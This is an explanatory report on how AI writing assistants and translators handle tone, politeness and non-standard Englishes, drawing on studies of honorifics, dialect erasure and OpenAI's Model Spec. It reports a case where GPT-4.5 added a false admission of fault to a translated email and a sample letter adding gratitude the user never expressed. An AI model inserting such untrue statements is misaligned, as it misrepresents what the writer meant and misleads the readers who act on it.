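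Preference training lowered convergence on British spelling in nine of the ten families and on informal English in all ten. The models could still write differently. When Kou and colleagues asked for replies in the user's own variety, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic texts, compared with about 1% without the request.

But the ranking of varieties existed before preference training. Before the later training stages, OLMo-2-7B already matched British spelling more than it matched African American English, for which it scored only 0.022. This suggests that the ranking came from the original training data, and that later training then moved the output for every variety closer to standard English.

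Kou and colleagues also looked for bias in the training step. They measured how much preference training changed the likelihood of paired replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After adjusting for length and for how likely each reply had been before training, they found that the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. However, they designed this test after registering their plans. The analysis they had registered found an effect in the same direction in nine families, but it was statistically clear in only two.

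The preference data contained little dialect for the models to learn from. In two of the main data sets, fewer than 1% of prompts triggered the researchers' dialect detectors. To test whether more examples would help, the researchers retrained a small model with extra pairs in which the better answer was in African American English or Singlish. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the data, made no detectable difference. Adding 60,000, a third of the data, increased matching in all four training runs, by varying amounts. So preference data can change the default, but in this model it took far more dialect than such data normally contain.

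All of these measurements concern a chatbot's replies, not its rewrites of a user's text. Whatever causes a chatbot to answer a Singlish question in standard English may not be what causes a rewriting tool to replace a user's Singlish. Researchers could ask a model from each stage of training to polish the same Singaporean email, which would show at which stage the Singlish particle "lah" disappears.

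## What happens when the assistant also translates?

An English rewrite doesn't have to show how well the writer and reader know each other. "Could you send the figures?" suits a teammate, a stranger or a director. When an assistant translates the same request into Korean or Japanese, it has to choose verb forms that depend on the reader's rank and closeness to the writer. The English may not indicate either, in which case the assistant has to assume a relationship that the writer never stated.

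### A choice that English leaves open

In Korean, "Did you see the report?" can become *bogoseo bosyeosseoyo?* The sentence breaks down like this:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *bogoseo* | report |
| *bo-* | see |
| *-si-* | respect for the person who does the seeing |
| *-eoss-* | past tense |
| *-eoyo* | courtesy towards the listener |

The parts of the verb contract when written together, and no word for "you" appears. An employee might say this to an older colleague. With a close friend, the employee would leave out both signs of respect and ask *bogoseo bwasseo?* With a director at a formal meeting, the question would probably be *bogoseo bosyeotseumnikka?* English speakers can ask all three people in the same words, but the Korean verb needs an ending, and the choice of ending depends on who is listening.

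Korean has six of these speech styles, though two are becoming less common, according to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026). Japanese verb endings also vary with the listener, which is one reason Ide considered discernment so important in Japanese politeness. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) explains that the wrong one can sound rude even in a grammatical sentence. Hindi has a similar set, and French has a simpler one, *tu* and *vous*.

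A human interpreter in the room can see who is senior, but an assistant often has only the text. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that English-to-Japanese translation systems frequently sound too casual or misuse honorifics unless someone explicitly controls the formality.

An assistant that knows only that the reader is a supervisor could choose suitable verb forms and still misjudge how much apology the situation needs. Lai collected apologies from 50 Japanese businesspeople for *ビジネスメールにおける日本語の対人配慮の示し方*, a study of consideration for others in Japanese business email. The writers used more considerate wording when the reader was more distant and powerful, but apologised for much the same things. When the problem was more serious, they used less of that wording and put more into the apology itself.

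Translating from Japanese into English forces a different choice, because Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. *Machigatta fairu o okurimashita* means "sent the wrong file" without specifying who sent it, but an English translation has to name someone. *JP-TL-Bench* notes that systems often fill such gaps with the wrong pronoun or swap people's roles. In this example, a wrong guess would blame the wrong person.

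### Five emails and three prompts

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested whether telling a model about the reader improves its choices. Americans working at a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from an employee to a supervisor. One asked for a deadline extension, one declined an event outside working hours, one disagreed with a timeline, one apologised for sending incorrect data, and one thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, translated each email into Japanese three times, with a different prompt each time:

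- **Plain:** "Please translate the following email to Japanese."
- **Reader named:** the model was to act as an experienced business translator and write politely, as a US-based subordinate addressing a Japanese supervisor.
- **Etiquette rules:** the same instructions, plus an explanation of Japanese forms of address, stock openings and closings, honorifics, indirectness and humility.

Two people then coded the emails with a scheme by Dániel Kádár and Juliane House, one of the organisers of the request and apology project. One coder was a specialist in cross-cultural pragmatics. The other, a native Japanese speaker, coded all 15 translations. In a separate experiment, 50 native speakers rated every translation from 1 to 7 on whether its politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and on whether they would do what the email asked.

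| | English originals | Plain | Reader named | Etiquette rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Family names | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecating phrases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Attempts to secure agreement, such as thanks in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average appropriateness | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Average willingness to comply | – | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

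The plain translations kept the American habit of using first names and only added a respectful suffix, such as *-san*. Naming the reader alone made the model switch to family names, and giving it the etiquette rules made it use job titles too. The original emails contained neither. In this experiment the model could leave a blank for the missing name, but an assistant in a real email program would have to look it up, ask or guess.

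Readers preferred translations made with more guidance, although the differences were small. Even translations from the plain prompt scored well above the midpoint of 4, so Japanese readers didn't generally find them rude. Describing the reader and adding etiquette rules both significantly improved appropriateness over the plain prompt, but only the rules significantly improved willingness to comply. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant on either measure, so a user who knows nothing about Japanese etiquette could get much of the benefit by describing the reader.

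Tenzer and colleagues expected the translations to become less direct with each prompt, but directness barely changed. This is weak evidence that the model can't adjust directness, because the coders found only four to six phrases to classify in each set of five emails. The prompts also changed several things at once. When a prompt named the reader, it also told the model to be polite and respectful, which might have improved the translations by itself.

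### The deadline email

In the English request for an extension, an employee asks for two more days to finish a report because a dashboard needed for it is out of date. The employee says the colleague responsible has promised to update the dashboard within 24 hours, apologises for any inconvenience, and promises to learn the update schedule.

With the etiquette rules, GPT-4.5 added the phrase *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly". The employee makes no such admission in the English email. By promising to learn the schedule, they perhaps concede that they could have planned better, but they blame the dashboard for the delay. If the employee had checked the dashboard every morning and the colleague had simply forgotten to update it, the English email would still be true, but the Japanese one, taken literally, would be false.

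The prompt probably encouraged the addition. It described how lower-status employees in Japan show humility and apologise more when imposing on superiors. It also included a request for humble phrases "where suitable", but no instruction to leave the explanation of the delay unchanged.

The phrase may be a conventional courtesy that Japanese readers take no more literally than English readers take "your humble servant". Tenzer and colleagues class it as self-deprecation that makes the request easier to accept. Ankara University's *お詫び*, a handout on apologising in Japanese, lists similar stock expressions, including "I caused you trouble through my carelessness" and "It was my lack of ability".

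Research on apologies gives this reading some support. In *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2012) asked 152 people to email a request for a favour. More of the Japanese writers apologised, while more of the Americans gave thanks. In follow-up questionnaires, Japanese respondents thought apologies reduced the threat to face in some ways. An apology in a Japanese request may therefore show only that the writer knows they are imposing.

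Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies*, asked more directly about blame in a survey of 38 American and 40 Japanese students, all women. On a seven-point scale, the Japanese students were more willing to apologise for something a co-worker had done (4.2 against 3.4) and agreed less strongly that they would accept blame only when they were at fault (3.9 against 5.1). A reader used to such apologies might well discount the phrase in the deadline email.

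The other reading is that the employee has now admitted a fault. The same survey gives this some support, because the Japanese students didn't reject the link between apology and guilt. Their average answer was 4.05, almost exactly neutral, compared with 4.82 for the Americans. Also, someone can say "I'm sorry for the trouble" about a delay they didn't cause, but someone who says "I failed to check" is giving a cause.

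Japanese writers do use the expression to give real causes, not only as a formula. In a template letter from Adobe, a company apologises for uneven paint on a product, attributes it to *kakunin-busoku* in the inspection before shipping, and promises to improve its inspections. The customer is plainly meant to believe this explanation. One template can't show how common this literal use is.

Tenzer and colleagues note that Japanese writers usually omit pronouns, but use them in apologies to accept full responsibility. The added phrase begins with *watashi no*, "my", which is also a reason to take it seriously.

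If readers do take it as an admission, Japanese custom may not protect the employee. In a second experiment, Maddux and colleagues showed about 200 American and Japanese students a job interview in which an accountant apologised for filing an incorrect tax return. When the error was deliberate, the Japanese students were more willing than the Americans to trust her with responsibility. When it came from inadequate knowledge, which is closer to a failure to check, the two groups didn't differ reliably. The accountant apologised in every version, so the experiment can't show whether she would have done better by not apologising.

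A supervisor who already knows about the dashboard could plausibly read the apology as courtesy. That reading is less safe to assume when the email is the supervisor's only source of information, or when someone later consults the email to find out why the report was late. An apology for the trouble caused, with no mention of checking, would have shown humility without changing the explanation.

### Fit and fidelity

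We can't tell from the ratings which reading is right, because the Japanese participants never saw the English emails. They could judge how well a message suited a Japanese workplace, but not whether it conveyed what the American had meant. A polite translation about a family illness instead of the dashboard might have scored just as well.

A loss of fidelity could even have improved the ratings. One question was whether participants, as supervisors, would be satisfied with the email. Supervisors may prefer an employee who accepts the blame to one who points to a colleague's dashboard, whatever happened. The reported averages combine all five emails, so they don't show whether the added admission had this effect.

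A better test would ask one group to read the English email and another to read the Japanese version, then ask both who caused the delay. If both groups named the dashboard's owner, it would be right to read the Japanese wording as courtesy. If readers of the Japanese version named the employee, the translation would have made the email more polite but also changed its account of who caused the delay.

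Japanese courtesies can cause the same problem in English. For their study of email drafts, Sakai and colleagues used an AI-written request for leave to attend a close friend's wedding. The apologetic English version asks the supervisor to excuse "this selfish request". A Japanese supervisor might hardly notice such a phrase, but an American one could wonder why the employee thinks going to a wedding is selfish.

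### Testing register and refusal

Researchers have started to build tests for these skills. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) introduced J-PragEval, which covers four features of Japanese, including honorific register and indirect refusal. Each item has two endings and two scenarios that are meant to differ only in the feature being tested. For example, an item might have a junior employee ask "Are you coming tomorrow?" to a client's senior manager in one scenario and to an old friend in the other. *Ashita irasshaimasu ka?* would suit the manager and *ashita kuru?* the friend.

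Braun tested TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, by calculating the probability the model gave each ending in each scenario. Longer endings tend to be less probable because they contain more words, so Braun divided each ending's score by its length. A model that handles register correctly should give a different ending the highest score when the listener changes.

| Feature | Correct ending preferred in first scenario | Correct ending preferred in second scenario | Preference changed with the scenario |
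|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific register | 55% | 34% | 93% |
| Indirect refusal | 0% | 2% | 43% |

The model's register preference nearly always changed with the listener's rank, but the form it preferred often conveyed the wrong level of respect.

The figures are also inconsistent. On 55 of the 56 refusal items, the model preferred the wrong ending in both scenarios. Since there were only two endings, its preference must have changed on nearly all the items or almost none, depending on whether the correct ending changes with the scenario. The reported rate of change, 43%, fits neither case. Braun mentions the same 0% when describing results without the correction for length, so the accuracy figures may have been calculated without that correction. The register figures are similarly inconsistent, which makes the 93% hard to rely on.

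Braun blames the refusal result on the test. The indirect refusals were much longer than the direct ones, and the paired scenarios differed in more than politeness. Braun wrote all the items, only 56 for each feature, and independent native speakers have yet to annotate them. J-PragEval is therefore more useful as a test design than as evidence about the assistants people use. It is also entirely in Japanese, so a model could pass and still misread an English writer's relationship with the reader.

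Register is at least easy to see in the text. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that AI judges confused two neighbouring Korean styles, whose statements often end in *-eoyo* and *-seumnida* respectively. Adding a simple check of the verb endings raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94. But that check only confirms that the software used the style it was told to use, so someone still has to decide which style the relationship calls for.

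An indirect refusal has no such ending to check. *Kentō sasete itadakimasu* literally means "we will consider it", but one set of instructions for classifying Japanese companies' answers in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) describes it as typically a polite deflection. Tenzer and colleagues give a similar office example, in which a Japanese colleague who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. might express hesitation by replying that it is "possible".

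A literal translation of "we will consider it" may leave an English-speaking client waiting for a decision that will never come. "We'd rather not" is clearer, but it turns a hint the company could have denied into an open refusal, and it is wrong when the company really is considering the proposal. A note explaining that the phrase often means no would let the client decide whether to ask again.

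### Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian

Most of this evidence comes from Japanese, usually paired with English. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten systems on translation between Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian, without English. For each of 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions on meaning, on purpose and tone, and on social fit, including honorifics and face. The same model then judged the translations.

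Choosing the more respectful form can be a mistake. In one example, an Indonesian speaker tells Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate produced an accurate Korean sentence with the formal ending *-seumnida*. A standard automatic measure of translation quality placed it in the top quarter, but it passed only 2 of its 23 checks because it was too cold for a situation that called for warmth.

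The table shows the average percentage of checks passed across the ten systems, with each recurring type of check counted equally.

| Type of check | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 69.9 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Purpose and tone | 56.8 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| Social fit | 51.4 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 55.6 |

In every language, the systems did best at preserving meaning and worst at social fit. The gap was largest in Korean, at nearly 28 points, and smallest in Bengali. Grammar that forces a choice can't fully explain the gap, because Korean has many speech styles but Bengali speakers also have to choose between three forms of "you". The systems were particularly weak at casual speech in Arabic and had trouble with endings that express emotion in Korean.

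Standard measures of translation quality mostly missed these problems in good translations. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own translations that each measure ranked in the top quarter, 10% to 12% passed at most 60% of their checks.

Haznitrama and Oh also tried four sets of instructions on about 1,090 difficult scenarios. Seven systems passed an average of 36.4% of checks with a basic instruction and 40.3% when they also received the conversation's context. A detailed brief about purpose, audience and tone raised the average to 49.0%, and a brief based on cultural information raised it to 51.3%. The first two sets told the systems to translate literally and not to adapt the tone, so much of the later improvement may come from removing those restrictions. The cultural brief helped Gemini 3.1 Pro most, raising its score from 64.1% to 75.2%, but two smaller models did worse with it than with the detailed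 brief.

The cultural brief also encouraged systems to "translate liberally", which risks changing the writer's meaning, as in the deadline email. Only about three of the 16 questions on a typical checklist concerned meaning. If a translation added a false admission of fault and one question caught it, the score would fall by about six percentage points, and the translation could regain those points by sounding more humble.

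To check the AI judge, Haznitrama and Oh asked 11 native speakers of the target languages to assess a sample of translations. The speakers agreed with 75% of the judge's verdicts and were often more lenient. Adjusting for their answers raised the average Korean score from 61% to 80%, but the Arabic score only from 55% to 56%. The adjustment mostly changed the scores for tone and social fit, so the real gap between those scores and the scores for meaning is probably smaller than the table shows.

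These speakers, like Tenzer's, worked without the original messages. Haznitrama and Oh looked for people fluent in both languages of each pair but couldn't find them. Yet depending on the language, 18% to 43% of the recurring types of check required knowing the original, which only the AI judge could read.

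## Whose norms should the assistant follow, and who should decide?

Tenzer and colleagues judged the translated emails by the reader's norms, asking Japanese readers whether the emails suited a Japanese workplace. A translator has little choice but to follow those norms, since hardly any of the writer's wording survives translation. But an assistant that rewrites English text in English could follow the writer's norms, the reader's, or those of the workplace or institution they share, or it could change only what the writer asked it to change.

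### Two messages and four answers

Both of these cases are constructed. An employee in Pune writes to Dan, an American manager they have never met:

> Sir, one doubt in clause 4 of vendor contract. Kindly clarify today itself, quote expires tomorrow.

In Indian English, a "doubt" is often just a question, and "today itself" stresses the day. Meanwhile, a blunt Dutch researcher reviews a Japanese author's paper for an English-language journal:

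> No control group, so the main conclusion does not hold. Redo the experiment or drop the claim.

Both writers press "Professional". Suppose that the employee's company wants deadlines at the top of every email, and that the journal asks reviewers to separate required changes from optional ones. An assistant might then return these versions:

| Whose norms | Employee to manager | Reviewer to author |
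|---|---|---|
| The writer's | Respected Sir, I have a doubt regarding clause 4 of the vendor contract. Kindly clarify the same today itself, as the quote expires tomorrow. | The study has no control group, so its main conclusion does not hold. The authors must repeat the experiment with one or withdraw the claim. |
| The reader's | Hi Dan, I have a question about clause 4 of the vendor contract. Could you answer it today, please? The quote expires tomorrow. | Thank you for the opportunity to read this paper. I am afraid that without a control group, the results do not support the main conclusion. Could you please repeat the experiment with one, or remove the claim? |
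| The institution's | Dan, I need an answer today because the vendor's quote expires tomorrow. My question is about clause 4 of the contract. | Required change: repeat the experiment with a control group, or remove the main conclusion, which the results do not support. |
| No change unless asked | Sir, I have one doubt in clause 4 of the vendor contract. Kindly clarify today itself, as the quote expires tomorrow. | There is no control group, so the main conclusion does not hold. Redo the experiment or drop the claim. |

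Every version keeps the employee's deadline and the reviewer's verdict, so an assistant can adopt any of these norms without losing the main point.

The best argument for following the writer's norms is that the message goes out under the writer's name and the writer has to answer for it. Readers also get to know people by how they write. An editor who has read ten of the Dutch reviewer's reports knows that the reviewer always writes "does not hold", and would wonder why the eleventh was full of thanks. But following the writer's norms can defeat the writer's purpose. If the assistant keeps the employee's word "doubt", Dan may misread it as an objection to clause 4 and forward the email to the legal department, which would be one of Thomas's pragmalinguistic failures.

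Following the reader's norms solves that problem, and most writers want the reader to understand them. But the assistant may not know what the reader expects. It may have only a Japanese surname to go by, and nationality is a poor guide to an individual. An author who has published in international journals for twenty years may prefer the blunt version. A message can also have several readers. The editor reads the review too, and decides whether to publish the paper. If the assistant softened the review further and wrote that a control group "could strengthen" the conclusion, the author might feel better, but the editor might accept a paper that the reviewer thinks is wrong.

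The reader's norms should also apply in both directions. When Dan writes to Pune, he should adapt. An assistant that makes the employee sound American but leaves Dan's emails alone is following American norms, whoever the reader is.

If the assistant follows an institution's norms, nobody has to guess about nationality, and a newcomer can look the norms up. These norms suit the reviewer's case particularly well, because the author and the editor both need to know which changes are compulsory. They suit the employee less well if the company's head office is in Denver and people there wrote the style guide, because the employee would then have to adapt every day and Dan never would. Many messages also pass between organisations that have no common style.

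Changing only what the writer asks for leaves the writer in control, but a one-word request like "Professional" leaves it unclear whether to change "Sir". The writers who most need help may also be unable to ask for it. The employee has no reason to ask about "doubt", because to them it is an ordinary word.

Whose norms the assistant should follow depends on the word. The case for following the reader's norms is strongest for "doubt", because the employee wants to ask a question and Dan may not recognise it as one. That case is much weaker for "Sir", which Dan will understand, so the employee should decide how to address a manager.

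### The argument against one correct English

Dan may understand "Sir" and still think less of the employee for writing it. An assistant that deletes the word protects the employee from that judgement, but it also treats the judgement as correct.

Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that AI tools reproduce a standard language ideology, the belief that one variety of a language is more correct or legitimate than the others. People who hold this belief see the standard variety as neutral and other varieties of English as departures from it.

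Ugwuanyi finds this belief throughout the development of a model. It shows in the imbalance in training text and in widely used tests of language ability, which target a narrow range of American English. Developers then pay people to rate and correct the output, and tell them to put correctness and consistency first. In one study across six countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, such workers felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. An Indian worker who followed such rules and corrected "today itself" would help train the model to treat the Pune employee's phrasing as bad English.

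The effects also appear in what models write. Fleisig and colleagues, whose 2024 research Ugwuanyi cites, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ten varieties of English. Replies to the non-standard varieties showed 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning content and 9% more comprehension failures than replies to Standard American English. Both models are now old, and the study tested how they replied to people's messages rather than how they edited them.

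Readers can enforce the standard too. In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that the word "delve" in a stranger's email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post had more than 17 million views. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school, long before ChatGPT. A *Guardian* article suggested that the model had picked up the word from African workers, because "delve" was common in Nigerian business English. A professor wondered on LinkedIn whether Nigerian workers had made ChatGPT's emails "overly polite".

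Ugwuanyi checked the claim about "delve" in a large collection of online news. "Delve into" appeared no more than 1.69 times per million words in any year from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023. It was most common in several Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria wasn't among the leaders. This weakens the Nigerian explanation but doesn't refute it, because news isn't business writing. The professor offered no evidence for the idea about politeness.

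Most of the paper's evidence comes from other people's studies, and none of it concerns tone rewrites directly. The evidence supports the claim that AI systems treat some Englishes as faulty, but it doesn't show how much a writer loses when an assistant changes "kindly" to "please". The paper does explain why a default in popular software matters more than one colleague's advice. If every assistant deletes "Sir", Dan will never see it often enough to learn that it is ordinary.

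AI could also make English more varied. The linguist Christian Mair describes a "standardisation paradox", in which English becomes more uniform and more varied at the same time. Models favour standard forms, but they also learn from social media posts and other text by people from all over the world. Ugwuanyi thinks it is unclear how much variety this can add while norms from richer countries dominate the systems.

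### Writers who want to meet the norm

The obvious reply is that the employee has to deal with Dan as he is now. The evidence of prejudice against some Englishes strengthens this reply, because it suggests that writing in them can put people at a disadvantage. A job applicant can't wait for recruiters to become more broad-minded. But the argument over "delve" shows that sounding like an assistant has disadvantages too. If a Nigerian applicant polishes a cover letter to avoid seeming unprofessional, a recruiter may decide that ChatGPT wrote it.

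Some of the most detailed accounts of the benefits come from autistic people. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism on Reddit, X and Tumblr, looking for first-hand accounts. Some people used ChatGPT to add courtesies to blunt drafts. Others pasted in messages they had received and asked what the sender meant.

One person wanted to tell a colleague that they had been in touch three times in a week, had got only a vague answer about "later", and now had furious users. ChatGPT wrote a calm message explaining that the writer's part of the system was working correctly and ending "I'll need you to take the lead on resolving it." Ma and colleagues describe this as turning a blunt demand into a neutral statement that sets a boundary. The message makes clear who has to act, but the part the writer quoted mentions neither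 the three earlier contacts nor the furious users, which were the colleague's best reasons to hurry.

Software can also be easier to ask than a person. *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites research by Jang and colleagues in which autistic people preferred language models to human colleagues for help with communication at work. The participants found the models more convenient, neutral and private. Someone who asks a colleague "Does this sound rude?" several times a day has to reveal their difficulty with tone each time.

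An assistant can also help without imposing a style. *TwIPS* (2024) describes a prototype texting app that lets autistic users check whether a message's emotional tone is likely to come across as they intend. It also suggests other wordings for messages that people might take badly. In the study, the app helped participants reflect on how they wrote.

Meeting the norm can become a burden, though. Many autistic people already put a lot of effort into masking, which means suppressing autistic traits to fit in. One person in the study by Ma and colleagues came to rely on ChatGPT so much that they couldn't send an email without it. They called this the "ultimate masking" and described it as "computer algorithms interacting with people through me".

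These posts can't show how common either experience is, because they come from people who chose to write about it. They also don't show whether colleagues responded better to the polished messages. The evidence about second-language writers has a similar gap. In Agarwal's experiment, AI suggestions saved the Indian participants time, but that doesn't necessarily mean an American boss would think better of their emails.

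The reader could also do some of the adapting. The tool in *NeuroBridge* helps non-autistic people understand autistic ways of expressing things, and how their own behaviour affects the conversation. A similar tool in Dan's inbox could explain that "doubt" often means "question" in Indian English. The employee would change nothing, and Dan would understand the next such email without help. But this works only if Dan has the tool and uses it, which the employee can't control.

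Both sides of this argument can be right, because each employee may gain by sounding American while all of them together make American English seem like the only professional kind. That is a reason to criticise the default more than the writer. It is sensible for an employee to knowingly choose an American style for their own message to Dan, but an employee who only pressed "Professional" didn't choose the style they received.

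### What OpenAI asks of its models

AI developers have some say in that default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model asked to transform text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should generally change only what the user asked it to change.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with computer code. If someone asks for labels showing what type of data a program uses, and the program contains a bug, the model should add the labels without fixing the bug. In a chat, it should also mention the bug, but when other software will use the output directly, it should add no comment. A "Professional" button may be more like the second case, since it may leave no room for remarks. The assistant could then leave "doubt" in the employee's email with no way to warn them.

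Under a second rule, OpenAI wants models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, but not to pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor implies. If the intent is unclear, the model can make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask. It should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question. These principles are sensible for a tone rewrite, but they don't determine whether "Professional" means professional by the standards of Pune or of Denver.

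When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI tells models to assume that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". This works for fixing a spelling mistake but is much less helpful for judging courtesy, because the employee and the Dutch reviewer are both reasonable and would write very different emails. OpenAI also tells the model to be courteous and professional by default in its own replies, like a colleague, but how colleagues speak to each other also varies between offices.

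OpenAI asks its models to describe less mainstream traditions respectfully and with proper context. In one of its examples, a user in traditional clothing asks for dinner recipes over video, and the model shouldn't base its suggestions on the culture it infers from the clothes. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't make an email more deferential because the writer has an Indian name. But an assistant that neither guesses nor asks will fall back on its usual style, which isn't culturally neutral.

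OpenAI is more definite about who decides. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that when instructions conflict, its models should give priority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from developers (the companies that build products on its models), and then to instructions from users. The maker of an email program could therefore impose a house style that overrides the writer's wishes. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects products with overly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors. That is less reassuring for employees, who often can't choose the software they use at work.

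The company acknowledged in the same document that its released models didn't yet fully behave as described. It has since updated the text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the changes of December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits. The summaries don't mention editing a user's text or choosing between norms of courtesy.

### When a courtesy is untrue

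An assistant that follows the reader's norms will often add thanks or an apology. These additions can seem harmless because thanking and apologising are acts, not statements of fact. Austin noted that someone who says "I congratulate you" without feeling pleased has still congratulated the other person, though insincerely.

However, many courtesies imply facts. "Thank you for your quick reply" implies that the reply was quick, and "Sorry I left this so late" implies that the writer delayed. If the employee wrote to Dan a minute after receiving the vendor's quote, an assistant that added this apology would make the employee take the blame for the vendor's timing. The admission of fault in the Japanese deadline email was similar.

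A useful test is whether the added words could lead the reader to believe something false and act on it. The reviewer may have found the paper a chore, but "Thank you for the opportunity to read this paper" is so common in reviews that the author learns nothing from it. But the reviewer thinks the design has a serious flaw, and an editor who reads "I enjoyed this well-designed study" may give that criticism less weight.

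Whether a phrase passes this test depends on the reader, as with the Japanese apology, so even an assistant that follows the writer's norms has to consider the reader's.

Expressions of feeling are harder to judge. "I really appreciate your hard work" is untrue if the writer thinks the colleague is lazy. People knowingly write such things to be gracious or to keep the peace. But when an assistant adds the sentence and the writer sends it without noticing, the writer tells a white lie without having decided to.

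A rewrite can also mislead by leaving something out. The reviewer would agree that "the paper might benefit from a control group," but an author who reads only that could reasonably think the main conclusion stands.

OpenAI says that by default, its models shouldn't mislead users or third parties by stating something untrue or deliberately withholding important information. This rules out even white lies told to make someone feel better, though a model may respond naturally to pleasantries such as "How are you?" A user can override the rule with an explicit instruction, but not an implicit one. On a natural reading, "Tell them I loved it" counts as explicit, but a click on "Friendly" doesn't. It is less clear how the rule applies to a message that the user will sign, because OpenAI's example of a forbidden white lie is about what a model tells its own user. In that example, the model assures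 a user who has cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive them.

Another of the document's examples is closer to a tone rewrite. A user who is fed up with their job asks for a professional resignation letter that makes clear they are tired of missing out on promotions. In one sample reply, the model offers a letter that "communicates gratitude", which the user never expressed. OpenAI marks this reply as a failure only because it ignores the user's long-term goals, such as saving for a home, and its explanation doesn't mention the gratitude.

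## Which remedies keep the meaning while changing the tone?

A tone rewrite fails by almost anyone's norms if it adds gratitude the writer never expressed or drops a deadline the writer needed. Researchers have tried six ways to prevent such failures, though most have tested only part of the problem. They have tried changing the instructions, restricting the model's choice of words, planning the rewrite around a particular reader, asking the writer a question first, retraining the model, and showing the writer what changed.

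### Telling the model what to keep

The easiest remedy is to add a phrase to the request. Navneet and colleagues tried this in their study of how often models erase Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian expressions. In their third prompt, they asked for better clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions". The average erasure rate was 29% lower than with the "professional" prompt, and similarity to the original rose slightly.

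Leaving out the word "professional" accounted for about two-thirds of that improvement, without any instruction to preserve anything. The second prompt, which asked only for clarity and grammar, lowered the rate by 19%. If the full 29% reduction applies equally to the 53% of markers that the "professional" prompt erased, about 38% of markers would still disappear.

Some of the surviving markers may also have lost their function. With the preservation prompt, Mistral-7B removed 19% fewer markers, but the share it kept in a "flattened" form rose from 8% to 23%. For example, if an assistant changed "Respected Sir, kindly clarify" to "Hi Dan, kindly clarify", the word "kindly" would survive, but Dan would hardly take it as deference. If the 19% is a difference in percentage points, the 15-point rise in flattened markers accounts for most of the apparent gain. But no speakers of these varieties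 confirmed that the function had changed.

Newer commercial models show a similar limit. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories, and tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions and the use of "I". Asking the models to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone" made the average change 32% smaller, but the style still shifted in the same direction. The instruction did more to prevent additions, such as dramatic phrasing, than deletions. That is a drawback for a tone rewrite, because most of the damage in the friendlier version of the project manager's message came from deleting the filing.

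Chen and Chen made more explicit requests in the MEZZO test. One was to "preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity", including how angry or polite the message sounded. Another was to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation. The table shows how much of a message each model changed, and how well software could still judge the message's toxicity and politeness.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: words changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity retained | Llama-3.1-8B: words changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity retained | Llama-3.1-8B: politeness retained |
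|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Polish, but preserve the tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Fix only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% | 99% |

When asked to preserve the tone, Qwen did so by changing almost nothing. Llama changed as much as before, and Chen and Chen describe it as largely ignoring the request. That is a little harsh, since its retention of toxicity rose from 42% to 64%, though its retention of distress fell from 86% to 82%. Asking Llama only to fix the grammar preserved the tone far better than asking it to preserve the tone.

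Chen and Chen say this happens because the same features can signal either hostility or carelessness. Three exclamation marks might mean the writer is furious or just typing fast, and a model can't keep the angry ones and remove the careless ones without more information about the writer.

Asking a model to preserve tone also does little for a writer who wants to change it. That writer needs to say what should stay, as in "Make this softer, but keep Thursday and the missed filing." Kaliutau's checklist suggests that naming specific points helps models detect changes, but none of these experiments tested this kind of rewriting request.

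### Restricting the model's choices

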